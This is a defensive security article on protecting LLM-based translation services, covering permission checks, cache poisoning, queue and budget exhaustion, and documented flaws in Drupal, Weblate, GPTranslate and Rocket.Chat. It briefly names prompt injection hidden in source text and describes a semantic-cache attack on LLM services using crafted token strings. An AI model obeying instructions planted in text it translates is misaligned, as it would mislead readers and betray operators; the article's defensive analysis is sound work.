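# Securing LLM-based translation services against source spoofing and queue exhaustion

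## How an LLM translation service works and where it can be attacked

An LLM translation service sends text to a large language model (LLM) and returns the translation to a person, a web page or another program. An LLM is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given an instruction to translate and a paragraph of German, it continues with the same paragraph in English. Technology companies sell such services to programmers, and the owners of websites, forums and software projects build them into their products. Attackers can misrepresent the input to such a service, and they can give it more work than it can handle or its owner can afford.

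A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and most model providers bill by the token. A translation job translates one source text into one target language. A queue holds jobs waiting to be processed, and a worker is a process that takes jobs from the queue and calls the model. A cache stores each finished translation under a label called the cache key, and the service checks the cache before paying for the same work again.

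A chatbot user fully controls what the model receives, but a translation service puts an application between the user and the model. The application turns the user's input into a query, processes the model's response and presents the result. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, classes this type of software as an "LLM-integrated application". The application contains almost every defence a translation service can have, and most of the mistakes are made there too.

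### The path of one request

The caller that starts a translation request may be a person who presses a button, a program that holds a key, or an event inside the system, such as a new forum post. The service first checks whether the caller is allowed to request a translation. Google Cloud's *Overview of the Cloud Translation API* describes role-based permissions, under which an account with the "User" role can translate text synchronously or in asynchronous batches. The translation company DeepL expects a secret key in the header of every request.

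Next, the service loads the source text. The request contains either the text itself, which is whatever the caller typed, or only an identifier, which the service uses to fetch the text from its own database.

The service then needs to know what language the text is in. With both Google and DeepL, callers can declare the language or leave it to software to detect. Detection is weakest on short texts. DeepL's *Language detection* warns that single words can produce a wrong result and recommends setting the language whenever possible. DeepL's API reference, *Translate Text*, says that a request without a declared language always goes to the company's newer models, whatever type of model the caller asked for, and can't use a custom glossary.

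Once the service has the text and language, it looks in the cache. If it finds a stored translation, it returns it to the reader at almost no cost. If it doesn't (a cache miss), it puts one or more jobs in the queue. (An API that answers while the caller waits may have no queue visible to the caller.) A worker picks up each job and builds the prompt, the full text sent to the model, which consists of the operator's instruction to translate followed by the source text. The worker waits for the answer and stores it under the cache key.

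The reader is the last step in the process and may not know that a model was involved. Discourse (2026), which makes widely used forum software, reports that Meta, its own community forum, translates every post into ten languages. Readers see no banner, only a small language icon beside the post's date. Search engines index the page in each language separately. A mistake in a stored translation therefore reaches a wide audience that has little reason to doubt it. On Meta, a Chinese topic title about a global Cloudflare outage was translated into English as "They all exploded when I woke up". This was not the result of an attack, but a forged title would have appeared in the same place. Several people tried to correct the translation but ran into errors, and it stayed up for a while.

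### Who supplies the text and who pays

Services that share this path can differ a good deal in who stands at either end of it.

The caller of a public translation API supplies the text and normally pays for its translation. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists text translation by its LLM at $10 per million characters of input and another $10 per million of output, for each target language. Translating a hundred emails of 3,100 characters each into one language costs $6.40 if the translations are slightly longer than the originals. DeepL bills a request even when the source and target languages are the same. But the advanced edition of Google's service charges the project that contains the translation model, so a caller with access to another project's model spends that project's money. Similarly, a company that puts an open web form in front of a translation API pays for all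 the text that visitors submit.

Some websites translate on demand. GPTranslate, a WordPress plugin, extracts the visible text of a page and stores the translation in a database. If the owner deletes a page's translation, the plugin makes it again when a visitor next requests the page. The owner wrote most of the text and pays the model provider, but visitors determine when the translation happens. Those visitors can be bots, and the first bot to reach an untranslated page starts a paid translation. In one 30-day period, Discourse's Meta forum had visits from 408,000 internet addresses with browsers set to Chinese, a figure that Discourse thinks almost certainly includes crawlers and bots.

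Forums that translate in the background, by contrast, pay for translation when users write posts, not when they read them. Discourse's *Content Localization* describes how the program translates each new post into every language the forum supports, then saves and reuses the results. A Spanish post on a forum that supports English and Japanese produces two translations, even if nobody reads them. This multiplication is the fan-out. The default settings limit the program to 50 posts, 50 topics and 50 categories an hour, and exclude posts above a length of 10,000 and content more than five days old. On a forum with ten languages, 50 posts can still produce up to 500 translations an hour. The program also sends edited posts back to the model, at most twice a day each. In a support thread, *AI Translation Progress Graph*, Discourse staff say that they set the hourly rate "very conservatively"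 and that owners may raise it as their budget allows.

Content and localisation platforms are the most complicated case. Weblate, an open-source platform for translating software interfaces, takes source strings from code repositories and lets staff, volunteers and contractors work on them. It can also send strings to machine-translation services that an administrator has set up. Much of its work begins with a webhook, an automatic message that a code-hosting site sends when a repository changes.

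| Deployment | Who supplies the source text | What starts a job | Who pays for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public translation API | The caller | A request with a key | Usually the account behind the key |
| Website translated on demand | The site owner, sometimes visitors through comments | A visit to a page with no stored translation | The site owner |
| Forum translated in the background | Any member | A new or edited post | The forum's operator |
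| Localisation platform | Anyone who can change the repository | A repository update, a user's request or an automatic rule | The platform's operator or the project |

An attack costs the attacker less when someone else pays for the translation. Users of a public API pay for their own jobs unless they are using a stolen key, but on an open forum the person who supplies the text or starts the job almost never pays.

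### Where each attack enters

Security writers have no agreed definition of "source language spoofing". Here it means that a caller declares a false source language, or that someone shapes a text so that automatic detection misidentifies its language. "Source spoofing", also not a standard term, covers any deception of the service about its input: a false language label, forged source text, or text that poses as an instruction. Only the last has an established name, prompt injection.

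Attacks on capacity include queue exhaustion and denial of wallet. In queue exhaustion, an attacker fills the queue faster than the workers can empty it, so legitimate jobs wait or disappear. In denial of wallet, the attacker runs up the victim's bill, which can happen without degrading the service.

| Step on the path | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|
| Caller | Use a stolen key, a fake account or a forged webhook |
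| Permission check | Request a translation of text that the caller may not read, or at another party's expense |
| Loading the source text | Pass off forged text as the original |
| Language detection | Declare a false language or mislead the detector |
| Cache lookup | Vary requests so that each one is a cache miss |
| Queue | Add jobs faster than the workers finish them |
| Worker | Submit texts that occupy a worker for a long time or make it retry |
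| Model prompt | Plant an instruction in the source text, or provoke a very long answer |
| Stored translation | Write a false translation straight into the store |
| Reader | Reach everyone who reads that language with a lie or a malicious script |

An attacker can enter the path at any row. *CVE-2026-9109 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in GPTranslate up to version 2.31 that let any visitor store translations without deceiving the model or waiting for a worker. An attack at one row can also affect another. If a service includes the declared language in its cache key, a caller who sends the same paragraph under twenty false language labels gets twenty cache misses, which add load to the queue.

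### What Weblate's threat models cover

A threat model documents what a system protects, whom it distrusts and what those people might do. Many threat models use STRIDE, a checklist that stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In STRIDE, spoofing means posing as someone else, which is narrower than its meaning in "source spoofing".

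Weblate is a useful example because it has published two threat models, and both have used the checklist. One covers the application, and an earlier version of it sorts threats by the checklist's six letters. The other, *Localization Threat Model*, covers translators from outside the organisation.

| STRIDE type | Application | Outside translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A forged webhook sets off repository updates | A fake account impersonates a real contributor |
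| Tampering | An attacker alters or replays a webhook message | A translator words a consent dialog misleadingly or hides a script in a string |
| Repudiation | The log credits a webhook's update to a service bot, so nobody can trace the sender | A translator denies responsibility for a bad string |
| Information disclosure | Webhook responses reveal that a private repository exists | A translator learns of an unreleased product |
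| Denial of service | A flood of webhooks or background tasks overwhelms the workers | Bulk junk translations overwhelm the reviewers |
| Elevation of privilege | A translator gains administrator rights | A translator gains rights over a whole project |

Junk translations fill a queue that people have to review, and an operator can't add reviewers as easily as worker processes. Weblate advises choosing a review workflow that matches the team's capacity and letting automatic quality checks catch what they can.

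Real software has been vulnerable to forged webhooks. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-232* (2025), a record in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Weblate before version 5.15 that let a single crafted webhook message trigger updates of many repositories. A message that came in at the caller step could therefore cause damage in the background work.

Weblate has since replaced the six-letter table in the application model with lists of what it does and does not promise about the software. According to the newest version, which Weblate (2026) reviewed for release 2026.11.2, the software now updates a repository only if its address exactly matches one in the webhook message. But it neither limits the rate of ordinary webhooks nor merges duplicates, so each matching message can schedule another update attempt, and even an unchanged repository requires a fetch over the network.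 In the version dated to May, Weblate (2026) told operators to put a rate limit in front of the webhooks. In the newest version, Weblate makes such controls optional because many legitimate projects send their messages through the same code host, and it relies more on capacity monitoring and limits on message size.

Weblate checks a user's permission when it accepts a background request into the queue, but the worker does not always check again. If the user loses access in the meantime, the work may still be completed. The worker does repeat the check for explicit repository actions.

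In the newest version, Weblate takes responsibility for enforcing the access and network restrictions that the operator configures, but treats the machine translation provider's behaviour as out of scope. It tells operators to regard each provider as a recipient of whatever text they send, and it does not guarantee a fixed limit on total translation volume. This boundary is defensible for a tool that can connect to many outside services. However, its wording classes a language model obeying an instruction hidden in a source string as provider behaviour, and a ruinous bill as a deployment matter. An operator who connects Weblate to an LLM therefore has to write a separate threat model for these risks.

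### An example service

The arithmetic in later sections uses one small service, which is invented. Its figures are round numbers and describe no real product.

The service translates each text that has no stored translations into 12 target languages, which creates 12 jobs. It has 4 workers, and a job takes 3 seconds. Each worker finishes 60 ÷ 3 = 20 jobs a minute, so the service can finish 4 × 20 = 80 jobs a minute. Its ordinary load is 40 jobs a minute. Real jobs vary in length and arrive in bursts, but on these numbers the workers are busy half the time and the operator would have no cause for concern.

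The margin looks thinner when counted in texts. Forty jobs a minute is between three and four new texts, and the spare capacity is enough for the same number again. Four extra texts a minute, which one person could paste in by hand, would add 48 jobs, bring the load to 88 and make the queue grow for as long as they kept coming.

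## Checking who may request a translation, and of what

A translation worker can load any text on the site, call a provider that bills for every token, and save the result. The person who requests a translation usually has far fewer rights, but if the service never checks them, that person can use the worker's rights instead. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to the file that held a computer company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

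The team chat program Rocket.Chat had the same fault in its translation feature. A caller sent a message ID to the translation endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests), and the server fetched the message with its own rights. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-32994 Detail*, any logged-in user could retrieve any message this way, including those in private groups and direct messages, because the code never called the function that checks access to a room. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32994* rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OSV's *CVE-2026-32995* (2026) covers a second route to the same feature, which checked neither the user nor the room and scored 7.5.

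The fault can also occur without a language model. In an older Drupal 7 module for multilingual sites, users with two translation permissions could see the titles and IDs of unpublished pages through the translation screen and its autocomplete box, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0748* (2026). Automatic translation makes the fault worse because the software also copies the text, sends it to an outside company and saves a new version.

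### Two faults in Drupal's AI translation modules

Drupal is an open-source system for managing website content, which site owners can extend with modules. One module, AI Translate, adds a link that sends a page to a language model and saves the translation. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a security advisory from 2 September, describes a flaw in the module, CVE-2026-84912. The module did not sufficiently check whether users had access to the item they wanted to translate, its fields or other items it referred to.

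Permission checks can easily miss referenced items. According to its Drupal project page, the AI Translate module follows references and translates the items they point to, down to a depth that the site owner sets or without limit. Suppose an editor may translate a public event page that refers to an unpublished price list. If the software checks permission only for the event page, it will translate the price list as well. If every item refers to three others and the depth is two, one click covers 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 items, and each needs its own check. A field, such as a note that only staff may see, can also have a stricter rule than the page around it.

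AI Translate has its own permission, "Create AI translation", which the owner grants to the roles that should use it. This permission lets users request translations but doesn't determine which items they may translate. *The translation submodule does not respect the content translation module permissions*, a public bug report by rhristov, noted that the AI button ignored the rules in Drupal's ordinary translation system, so users could translate content that those rules denied them. Drupal's *Inline Entity Form Dialog* (2026) describes the same kind of flaw in another module, which relied on a general permission to open administration pages and never checked whether the user could create or update the item in question.

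Site owners may have to update two packages. AI Translate was part of Drupal's AI module until version 1.4.0, when it became a separate project, but the September advisory still lists versions 1.4.0 to 1.4.7 of the AI module as affected. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Issues 16 Contributed-Project Advisories, Including Five Critical Flaws* (2026) reports a related advisory for the separate project, with fixes in its versions 1.3.2 and 1.4.1. At the time, 17,818 sites reported using the AI module, though this number doesn't show how many used it for translation.

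Drupal's *AI Content Translator* (2026), published three months later on 2 December, covers much the same fault in a different module (CVE-2026-142517). A user with the "Translate content with AI" permission could start translations of content they were not allowed to view or translate. The module could also change the site's interface translations without the permission Drupal requires. Interface text includes buttons and menus, so one false translation there can appear on every page.

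An earlier release of AI Content Translator, version 1.0.1, already left translations alone if a person had written or edited them, unless someone explicitly asked for an overwrite, as TheDropTimes' *AI Content Translator 1.0.1 Released for Drupal 11.1 and 12* (2026) reports. This prevents accidental overwrites but can't replace a permission check, since an attacker can ask for the overwrite.

### Who may change the service's settings

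An attacker who can change a translation service's settings can abuse the service without requesting a translation. The plugin Smartcat Translator for WPML connects multilingual WordPress sites to Smartcat, a commercial translation platform. In versions up to 3.1.77, one endpoint lacked a permission check, so anyone on the internet could overwrite the account ID, the secret keys and the addresses of the servers that the plugin contacts. Wordfence (2026), a WordPress security company, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-4683 and says it allowed an attacker to hijack the translation service or shut it down. By replacing Smartcat's server address with their own, an attacker could collect every text the site sent for translation and return whatever they liked.

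In Weblate, the attacker needed a role with the right to set the address of a machine translation service. The per-project Administration role includes that right, and a project administrator could enter an address inside the operator's own network. Weblate tested the new setting by sending a request to that address and put up to 200 characters of the response into an error message, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33121 · Weblate · Weblate* (2026). Two hundred characters is enough for a password or an access key. NVD (2026) classes this flaw, CVE-2026-34244, as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. It is another confused deputy, because Weblate's server can reach internal machines that the administrator can't.

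| Software and flaw | Affected versions | Severity | What the attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal's AI module, CVE-2026-84912 | Before 1.3.13, and 1.4.0 to 1.4.7 | 13 out of 25 | An account with common permissions | 1.3.13 and 1.4.8 |
| AI Content Translator, CVE-2026-142517 | Before 1.0.2 | 14 out of 25 | An account with common permissions | 1.0.2 |
| Smartcat Translator for WPML, CVE-2026-4683 | Up to 3.1.77 | CVSS 6.5 | Nothing, not even an account | 3.1.78 |
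| Weblate, CVE-2026-34244 | Before 5.17 | CVSS 5.0 | The Administration role in one project | 5.17 |

Drupal scores vulnerabilities on its own 25-point scale, which doesn't convert to CVSS. Both attacks are simple and can reveal and change some data, and Drupal knew of no public exploit code for either. AI Content Translator scores one point higher than the AI module only because every configuration of it is vulnerable, while a change of settings can block the attack on the AI module. Site owners who can't update AI Content Translator immediately can remove the "Translate content with AI" permission from roles they don't fully trust, which should stop those users from starting forbidden translations. The WEBLATE_MACHINERY setting lets Weblate operators restrict which translation services projects may use.

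The right to edit a project should not include the right to choose where the server sends its requests. Webform, a Drupal module for building forms, had combined the two. In September 2026 Drupal added a separate permission for remote addresses and advised owners to grant it only to trusted roles. A translation service can go further by letting project administrators pick from a list of providers the operator has approved. The service should also leave the remote server's response out of its error messages.

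### The checks, in order

The service first has to authenticate the caller, that is, establish which person or program sent the request. A valid login cookie is weak evidence that the person meant to send the request. Drupal's *Ray Enterprise Translation* (2026) describes a translation module whose callback settings an attacker could change by luring a privileged user to a crafted web page. The page made the user's browser change the settings, so the browser acted as a confused deputy. The usual defence is for the server to put a secret value in each form, which a page on another site can't read, and to reject requests without it.

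The next check covers three separate permissions: to read the source text, to write the translation and to spend money on it. One person may hold any combination of them. A volunteer who translates by hand needs to read and write but does not need the model. An editor may order machine drafts that only a translator can approve. A single "translate" permission hides these differences, and developers most easily forget the right to spend because a free translation screen never needed it. A Drupal tool for managing translation work does separate it, with a permission called "Create translation jobs". DrupalCenter's *Drupal Security* (2026) mentions this permission because an attacker needed it to exploit a database flaw in a connected module. The check should also cover whose budget the job uses, which on Google's service can be another project's.

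A user's permission to write can depend on the target language. Drupal's *Allowed Languages* (2026) describes a module that limits which content a user can edit based on the content's language, but did not sufficiently enforce that limit when the user created new content. This gap would directly affect a translation service, because the first translation into any language is a new item.

Read permissions apply to stored translations too. If the service checks the cache before it checks permissions, a reader can receive the French version of a page they aren't allowed to read in the original. Webform had a fault of this type, in which one user could receive a cached response prepared for another. A translation should therefore inherit the access rule of its source, so that hiding the source also hides all of its translations. Audit logs need the same care, since they can leak any source text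 they record.

The service then repeats the read and write checks for every item the text refers to. If an item fails, the service can leave that reference untranslated and continue with the rest. The message to the user shouldn't contain the item's title, which may itself be confidential.

All of these checks happen before the job enters the queue, and rights can change while it waits. On the example service, which finishes 80 jobs a minute, a backlog of 2,400 jobs delays the newest one by half an hour. Meanwhile, a moderator may hide the post or an employer may close the user's account. Workers don't always check again, and Weblate's are one example. The job record should therefore hold the requester's ID and the item's ID. When the job starts, the worker loads the item and checks whether the requester may still read it and spend money on it. Before saving the result, the worker checks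 whether the requester may still write it. Automatic jobs, such as those for new forum posts, have no requester. They can run under a special account that can read only public posts, so an attacker who misuses the account gains few rights.

Finally, the provider's key has to stay on the server. Anyone who holds the key can call the provider directly and skip every check in this section. Drupal's *Slick Carousel* (2026), a page of advisories from August, includes one for DXPR Builder, a tool for designing pages with AI. When a site owner turned on its AI agent features, the module put an access token into the settings it sent to every visitor's browser. GPTranslate has also exposed a key. The browser needs to send only an item's ID and a target language, and the server can add the key when it calls the provider.

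### A permission table with tests

The table below applies these rules to a site with four roles. Each cell gives the rule and then a test request that the service should refuse.

| Permission | Reader | Author | Translator | Administrator of one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source text | Published texts. Test: request a draft by its ID. | Published texts and own drafts. Test: translate a page that refers to another author's draft. | Published and assigned texts. Test: request a private text from outside the assignment. | All texts in the project. Test: request a private text from another project. |
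| Write the translation | None. Test: submit a translation of a public page. | Translations of own texts. Test: overwrite the translation of another author's text. | Assigned texts and languages. Test: create a first translation in an unassigned language. | All translations in the project. Test: change the interface text of the whole site. |
| Spend the budget | None. Test: request a language that has no stored translation. | Own texts, up to a limit. Test: start a job after reaching the limit. | Assigned texts and languages. Test: order all 12 languages at once. | The project's budget. Test: charge a job to another project. |
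| Change the provider's settings | None. Test: send new credentials without logging in. | None. Test: send new credentials while logged in. | None. Test: look for the key in the page and in the server's responses. | A choice of approved providers. Test: enter an internal network address. |

A service that refused every request would pass all sixteen tests, so each cell that grants a right also needs a test request that should succeed. The tester should check the stored data as well as the reply, because software can report an error after it has already queued a job or saved a change. A permission's name is not evidence of what it allows. Drupal corrected an accessibility module whose "view" permission let users edit and delete data.

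Permission tests need to run twice, once with an ordinary account and once without logging in. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QXNF2N9K* describes a flaw that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in Rocket.Chat's method for deleting files. The method checked permissions only if the request included a user ID, so it refused logged-in users who lacked permission but deleted files for anyone who sent the request without logging in.

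Each test should also cover every route to the translation function. Rocket.Chat's translation feature had two routes, and both lacked a check on the room. AI Translate accepts requests from its web page and the command line, and its 1.4 versions also let AI agents start translations. Agents can reintroduce the fault. Drupal's *AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that loaded content for an agent without sufficiently checking permissions. If developers put the check inside the function that loads the text, rather than behind each button, a new route can't easily bypass it.

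### Anonymous readers

Whether a visitor without an account should be able to start a translation is a harder decision, because both answers have a real cost.

One argument for letting people request translations without an account is that many readers come from a search engine, want one page and will leave if they have to sign up, particularly if the form is in a language they can't read. If the source is already public, translating it reveals nothing that was private. Requiring accounts may also keep out fewer attackers than operators hope, since a program can often register as easily as a person can.

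Requiring an account lets the service apply limits per account, charge the work to a budget and suspend an abuser without blocking everyone who shares a network address. An attacker must also register each new identity, which takes longer if the site confirms an email address or makes new members wait before they can start jobs.

On the example service, four anonymous visits a minute to untranslated pages would overload the queue if each visit started translations into all 12 languages. If each visit starts only the translation the visitor requested, the spare capacity covers 40 such visits a minute, but even one non-malicious web crawler can exceed that rate.

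Operators can avoid much of the conflict by letting anyone read a stored translation of a public text but requiring an account to start a new one, as in the table. The site then translates each text when its author publishes it, so visitors add almost no cost. The operator pays for some translations that nobody reads, which is reasonable for a site with a few hundred pages but hard to justify for an archive of a million.

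A large archive may have to let visitors start translation jobs. It can include a signed token with each page that permits one translation of that page into one language, and set a fixed daily budget for all anonymous requests. A Drupal module that resizes images on request similarly required a valid token from anonymous visitors, and Drupal treated a way around that check as a possible denial of service. Tokens stop callers from requesting arbitrary texts and languages, but a crawler that loads every page will collect a valid token from each, so only the daily budget limits the bill. Once that budget runs out, visitors see the original text until the next day. An attacker can exhaust it deliberately, so readers with accounts should have a separate budget.

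## Making sure the source text and the stored translation are genuine

A caller who passes every permission check can still forge the source text by submitting text that the site never published and claiming it came from the site. The caller can also put a false translation into the store, where later readers will receive it. Security engineers call this second attack cache poisoning.

Suppose a newspaper's translate button sends the article's text from the reader's browser to the server. Readers control their browsers, so any of them can replace the article with other text. A reader who submitted a 500,000-character novel would cost the newspaper about $10 per target language at Google Cloud's prices, or $120 for 12 languages. The damage is worse if the request also contains the article's ID and the server stores the result under it. The model then translates the forged text accurately,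 and people reading the article in French see a story the newspaper never published.

### GPTranslate's public key

GPTranslate accepted translations from visitors because visitors' browsers helped produce them. According to the manual, JExtensions Store's *GPTranslate*, even the plugin's own crawler opens each page as a browser would and waits until the plugin has saved the result on the server. The endpoint that stores translations therefore had to accept requests from people without accounts.

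The plugin required a key with each request. According to Wordfence (2026), the plugin made this key by applying SHA-256 to the site's address, then printed the key in the HTML of every page. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any text into a 64-character string that can't feasibly be reversed. That protects a secret input, but a site's address is public, so an attacker could compute the key without opening a page.

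The plugin also failed to clean translations when it received them or escape them when it displayed them. (Escaping converts characters such as angle brackets so that a browser shows them as text instead of running them as code.) Any visitor could store a "translation" containing a script, which then ran in the browser of everyone who opened the affected page. If a logged-in administrator opened it, the script could act with an administrator's rights. Wordfence rates the flaw, CVE-2026-9109, at 7.2 on the CVSS scale. The case is useful mainly as a lesson in design, because the plugin had only about 500 active installations in July 2026, by Wordfence's count.

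Version 2.32 came out on 22 May 2026, three weeks before Wordfence published the flaw. Dagelmore (2026), in *GPTranslate Changelog*, lists four security changes.

| Change in version 2.32 | What it prevents | What it can't prevent alone |
|---|---|---|
| The translation editor no longer inserts stored translations as raw HTML | A stored script running in the editor | A false translation in plain words |
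| The plugin escapes angle brackets in the data it places in administration pages | A translation that closes the surrounding script block and opens its own | A false translation in plain words |
| A random secret, kept in the database, replaces the predictable key | Working out the key from the site's address | Reading the secret in any page that contains it |
| Requests that store or synchronise translations need a WordPress nonce, a temporary value from the site | Another website making a visitor's browser send the request | A visitor copying a nonce from the site's own page |

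The last two changes depend on what browsers still receive. Dagelmore doesn't state whether the new secret reaches them. ZeroPath's *GPTranslate WordPress Plugin CVE-2026-9109* (2026), an analysis written by AI, says that the secret no longer appears in the HTML. WordPress gives all logged-out visitors the same nonce, so the nonce can't distinguish an honest visitor from an attacker. As long as logged-out visitors can store translations from their browsers, an attacker can store false ones. Moving the translation to the server removes this problem.

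Dagelmore strengthened the synchronisation function six days later, in version 2.32.7, and strengthened the storage and validation of the key's hash in version 2.33.2. Synchronisation copies a translation to every page with the same original text, so a false translation of one menu label could spread across the whole site.

### A caller who chose the cache key

An older flaw, CVE-2024-29042, affected a JavaScript package called "translate", which sends text to conventional translation services such as Google Translate and DeepL. Before version 3.0.0, a caller who controlled the package's options could change the translations that other users received (NVD, 2024). Any translation cache can have the same fault, including one that stores a language model's output.

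The package's main function took a text and either a target language or a set of options. One option, "id", replaced the cache key. If a developer passed the "language" field of a web request straight to the function, expecting something like "nl" for Dutch, an attacker could send a set of options instead.

Vulners' *Cache Poisoning Vulnerability* (2024), a copy of the package's security advisory, describes an attacker who requests a Dutch translation of "I hate you" but supplies the key that the package would build for "I love you". The package stores the correct translation of "I hate you" under that key, so the next user who asks for "I love you" in Dutch receives the Dutch for "I hate you". The key was easy to guess because it contained the languages, the translation service and the text in plain form. Hashing the text wouldn't have helped, since the attacker could have computed the hash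 too.

npm's *translate* documents the repaired package, in which callers can set only the source and target languages for each request. The developer sets the cache's lifetime, the translation service and its credentials separately. Unless the developer sets a lifetime, translations, including any poisoned ones, stay in the cache until the program restarts or someone purges them. A server should still check each language field against its own list of codes before passing it on.

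A cache entry has a key and a value. GPTranslate let strangers supply the value, and "translate" let them supply the key.

### A design in which the caller supplies neither

A service that translates its own content can take both out of the caller's hands:

1. The client sends an item's ID and a target language, and the server rejects any language it doesn't offer.
2. The server checks the caller's permissions and loads the text from its own database.
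3. The server verifies the source language, since each false label would otherwise produce another key and another cache miss.
4. The server computes the key from a hash of the text, the verified source language, the target language, and the versions of the model and the prompt.
5. If the store has no entry under that key, a worker translates the text and saves the result. No other process may write to the store.
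6. The website escapes the translation when it displays it, as it would a comment from a stranger.

Mastodon, an open-source social network, follows the first two steps. Its translation endpoint takes a post's ID and a target language, so callers can't submit their own text. It also requires an access token and refuses posts that aren't public or unlisted. In a modified version of Mastodon, whose code appears on Code Climate, the server loads the post by its ID and builds the cache key from the ID, the time of the last edit, the target language and two settings. An edit changes the key, so readers don't receive a translation of the old text. But saving a post again could cause a new translation even if its wording hasn't changed, which a key based on a hash of the text avoids.

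Operators can enforce the fifth step in the database by giving the web server an account that can only read the translation store and the worker an account that can write to it. After the permission checks, corrections by human translators can go into a separate table that records who made them. Then a flaw in the website's code doesn't automatically let visitors write to the translation store.

The worker should compute the key by hashing the same copy of the text that it sends to the model. If the server computes the key when it accepts a job and the worker loads the text later, an author could publish "Add to basket", let the server compute the key, and change the text to an insult while the job waits. The worker would then store the translated insult under the key for "Add to basket", and every page with that label would display it.

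Escaping works for plain text, but some services translate formatted text. Mastodon's endpoint, for instance, returns HTML paragraphs. A model can add links or tags that weren't in the source, so the service should remove all markup except a short list of permitted tags from the translation, even if it has already cleaned the source.

### Building one key

Drupal's AI Translate module originally sent every field to the model each time someone translated a page. Drupal's *Translation result caching and cross-field deduplication* describes how a page with ten identical button labels therefore needed ten model calls, and proposes a cache. Drupal's *Add translation result caching and cross-field deduplication* contains the code. In a test with a live model, the first translation of a sentence took 806.4 milliseconds and the second, from the cache, took 0.2.

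The test also produced real keys. For an English page title that became "Unsere Dienstleistungen" ("Our services"), SHA-256 gives a hash that begins with 090aee4c. The code puts the module's name and the two languages in front:

`ai_translate:en:de:090aee4c…`

If the source language is unknown, the code writes "auto" in its place, which keeps that entry apart from those with a stated language. The full design needs the model and prompt versions as well, and a service with several customers also needs the customer's name. With invented names for these, the key becomes:

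`shop:en:de:model-2026-11:prompt-7:090aee4c…`

The caller chose only the language code "de", from a fixed list, and the server supplies everything else. The model's name should identify a fixed version, because a provider can change the model behind a name ending in "latest" while the key stays the same.

Drupal's code leaves the model and prompt out of the key. It labels each entry and discards the matching entries when an administrator saves the related settings. This is simpler and accounts for prompt edits, but it can also discard good translations when someone changes an unrelated AI setting. If the key includes the model and prompt versions, the old entries are still valid when an administrator switches to another model and back. However, someone may edit the prompt and forget to raise its version number, so the software should raise it automatically or use a hash of the prompt instead.

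Either way, changing the model can be expensive. In a support thread, *What happens to translations when LLM changes?*, the owner of a Discourse forum reported using millions of tokens a day after replacing the translation model, while the progress bar stayed at 95%. The owner suspected that the forum might be retranslating everything, though the report alone isn't enough to confirm this. On the example service, retranslating 1,000 stored texts into 12 languages would require 12,000 jobs, which would take five hours with spare capacity for 40 jobs a minute. The service can spread the work over several nights and keep showing the old translations until the new ones are ready.

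The key should include anything else that affects the translation. If it leaves out a glossary or a note about tone that a caller supplied, that caller's choices will affect everyone who later requests the same text. Drupal's code has a similar gap, because other modules can rewrite the prompt or switch the provider just before the call, and the cache can't detect the change. Its developer documented the gap and advises sites where these changes vary by request to leave the cache off.

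The code also does not store failures or empty results. The module can return an empty string after a network error, and without this rule the cache would store it permanently as the translation. An attacker who could cause errors at the right moment could then erase pages in one language.

### Why the match should be exact

A small change to a text produces a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello world" begins with b94d27b9, while the hash of "Hello World" begins with a591a6d4. Instead of matching hashes, some LLM services use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer if a new request is close enough in meaning to an old one. The cache compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

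Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that attackers can exploit a cache's tolerance for inexact matches. The researchers added a string of tokens to a malicious request and adjusted it until the cache treated the request as equivalent to a victim's harmless one. The victim then received the answer to the malicious request. The attack achieved a hit rate of 86% without access to the inner workings of the embedding model, because the researchers could practise on a public one. A cache that accepts looser matches saves more money but is easier to deceive, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this conflict is inherent in the design.

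*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further check. When the cache finds a match, a small model writes the first 20 or so tokens of a fresh answer, and the service uses the stored answer only if its opening is similar. In the paper's experiments, this cut the attack's hit rate to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the legitimate hits. But the proof behind the check assumes the false answer differs substantially from the true one and that the difference shows in the opening. A forged translation that changes only the account number in the last line of an invoice satisfies neither assumption.

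Semantic caching is a poor fit for translation, even without an attacker. "Payment is due on 1 May" and "Payment is due on 7 May" are close in meaning, but a reader who receives the wrong one may pay late. Exact matching is the better choice, although it requires more model calls.

### Services that must accept free text

A public API can't load the text from its own database, because the caller has the only copy. Ayrshare's *Translate Post*, for example, documents an endpoint that takes a text and a target language from anyone with a valid key. The service can't verify that the text is genuine, but it can limit the effects of a forged one.

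A separate cache for each tenant, meaning each customer organisation, limits the damage if the cache key turns out to have a flaw. If the key is sound and only the worker writes to the cache, a shared cache shouldn't give one tenant another's false translation. Separate caches also protect privacy because, as Liang and colleagues note, differences in response time can reveal one customer's requests to another. With a difference like the one in Drupal's test, 806.4 milliseconds versus 0.2, a caller could submit a guess at a rival's press release and learn from the speed of the reply whether someone had already translated it.

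Keeping a separate cache for each tenant costs more money. If 100 tenants each translate the same 500 interface labels, separate caches require 50,000 translation jobs per language, compared with 500 for a shared cache. An operator can reduce the bill by sharing a list of common phrases it has translated in advance and keeping everything else separate.

The operator should also avoid publishing free-text translations under its own name. If a bank's website gives each translation a permanent address, a fraudster can submit a fake notice about a frozen account and send customers a link to it on the bank's real domain. The service should return the translation only to the person who requested it, label the text as user-submitted, and keep it off public pages and out of search engines.

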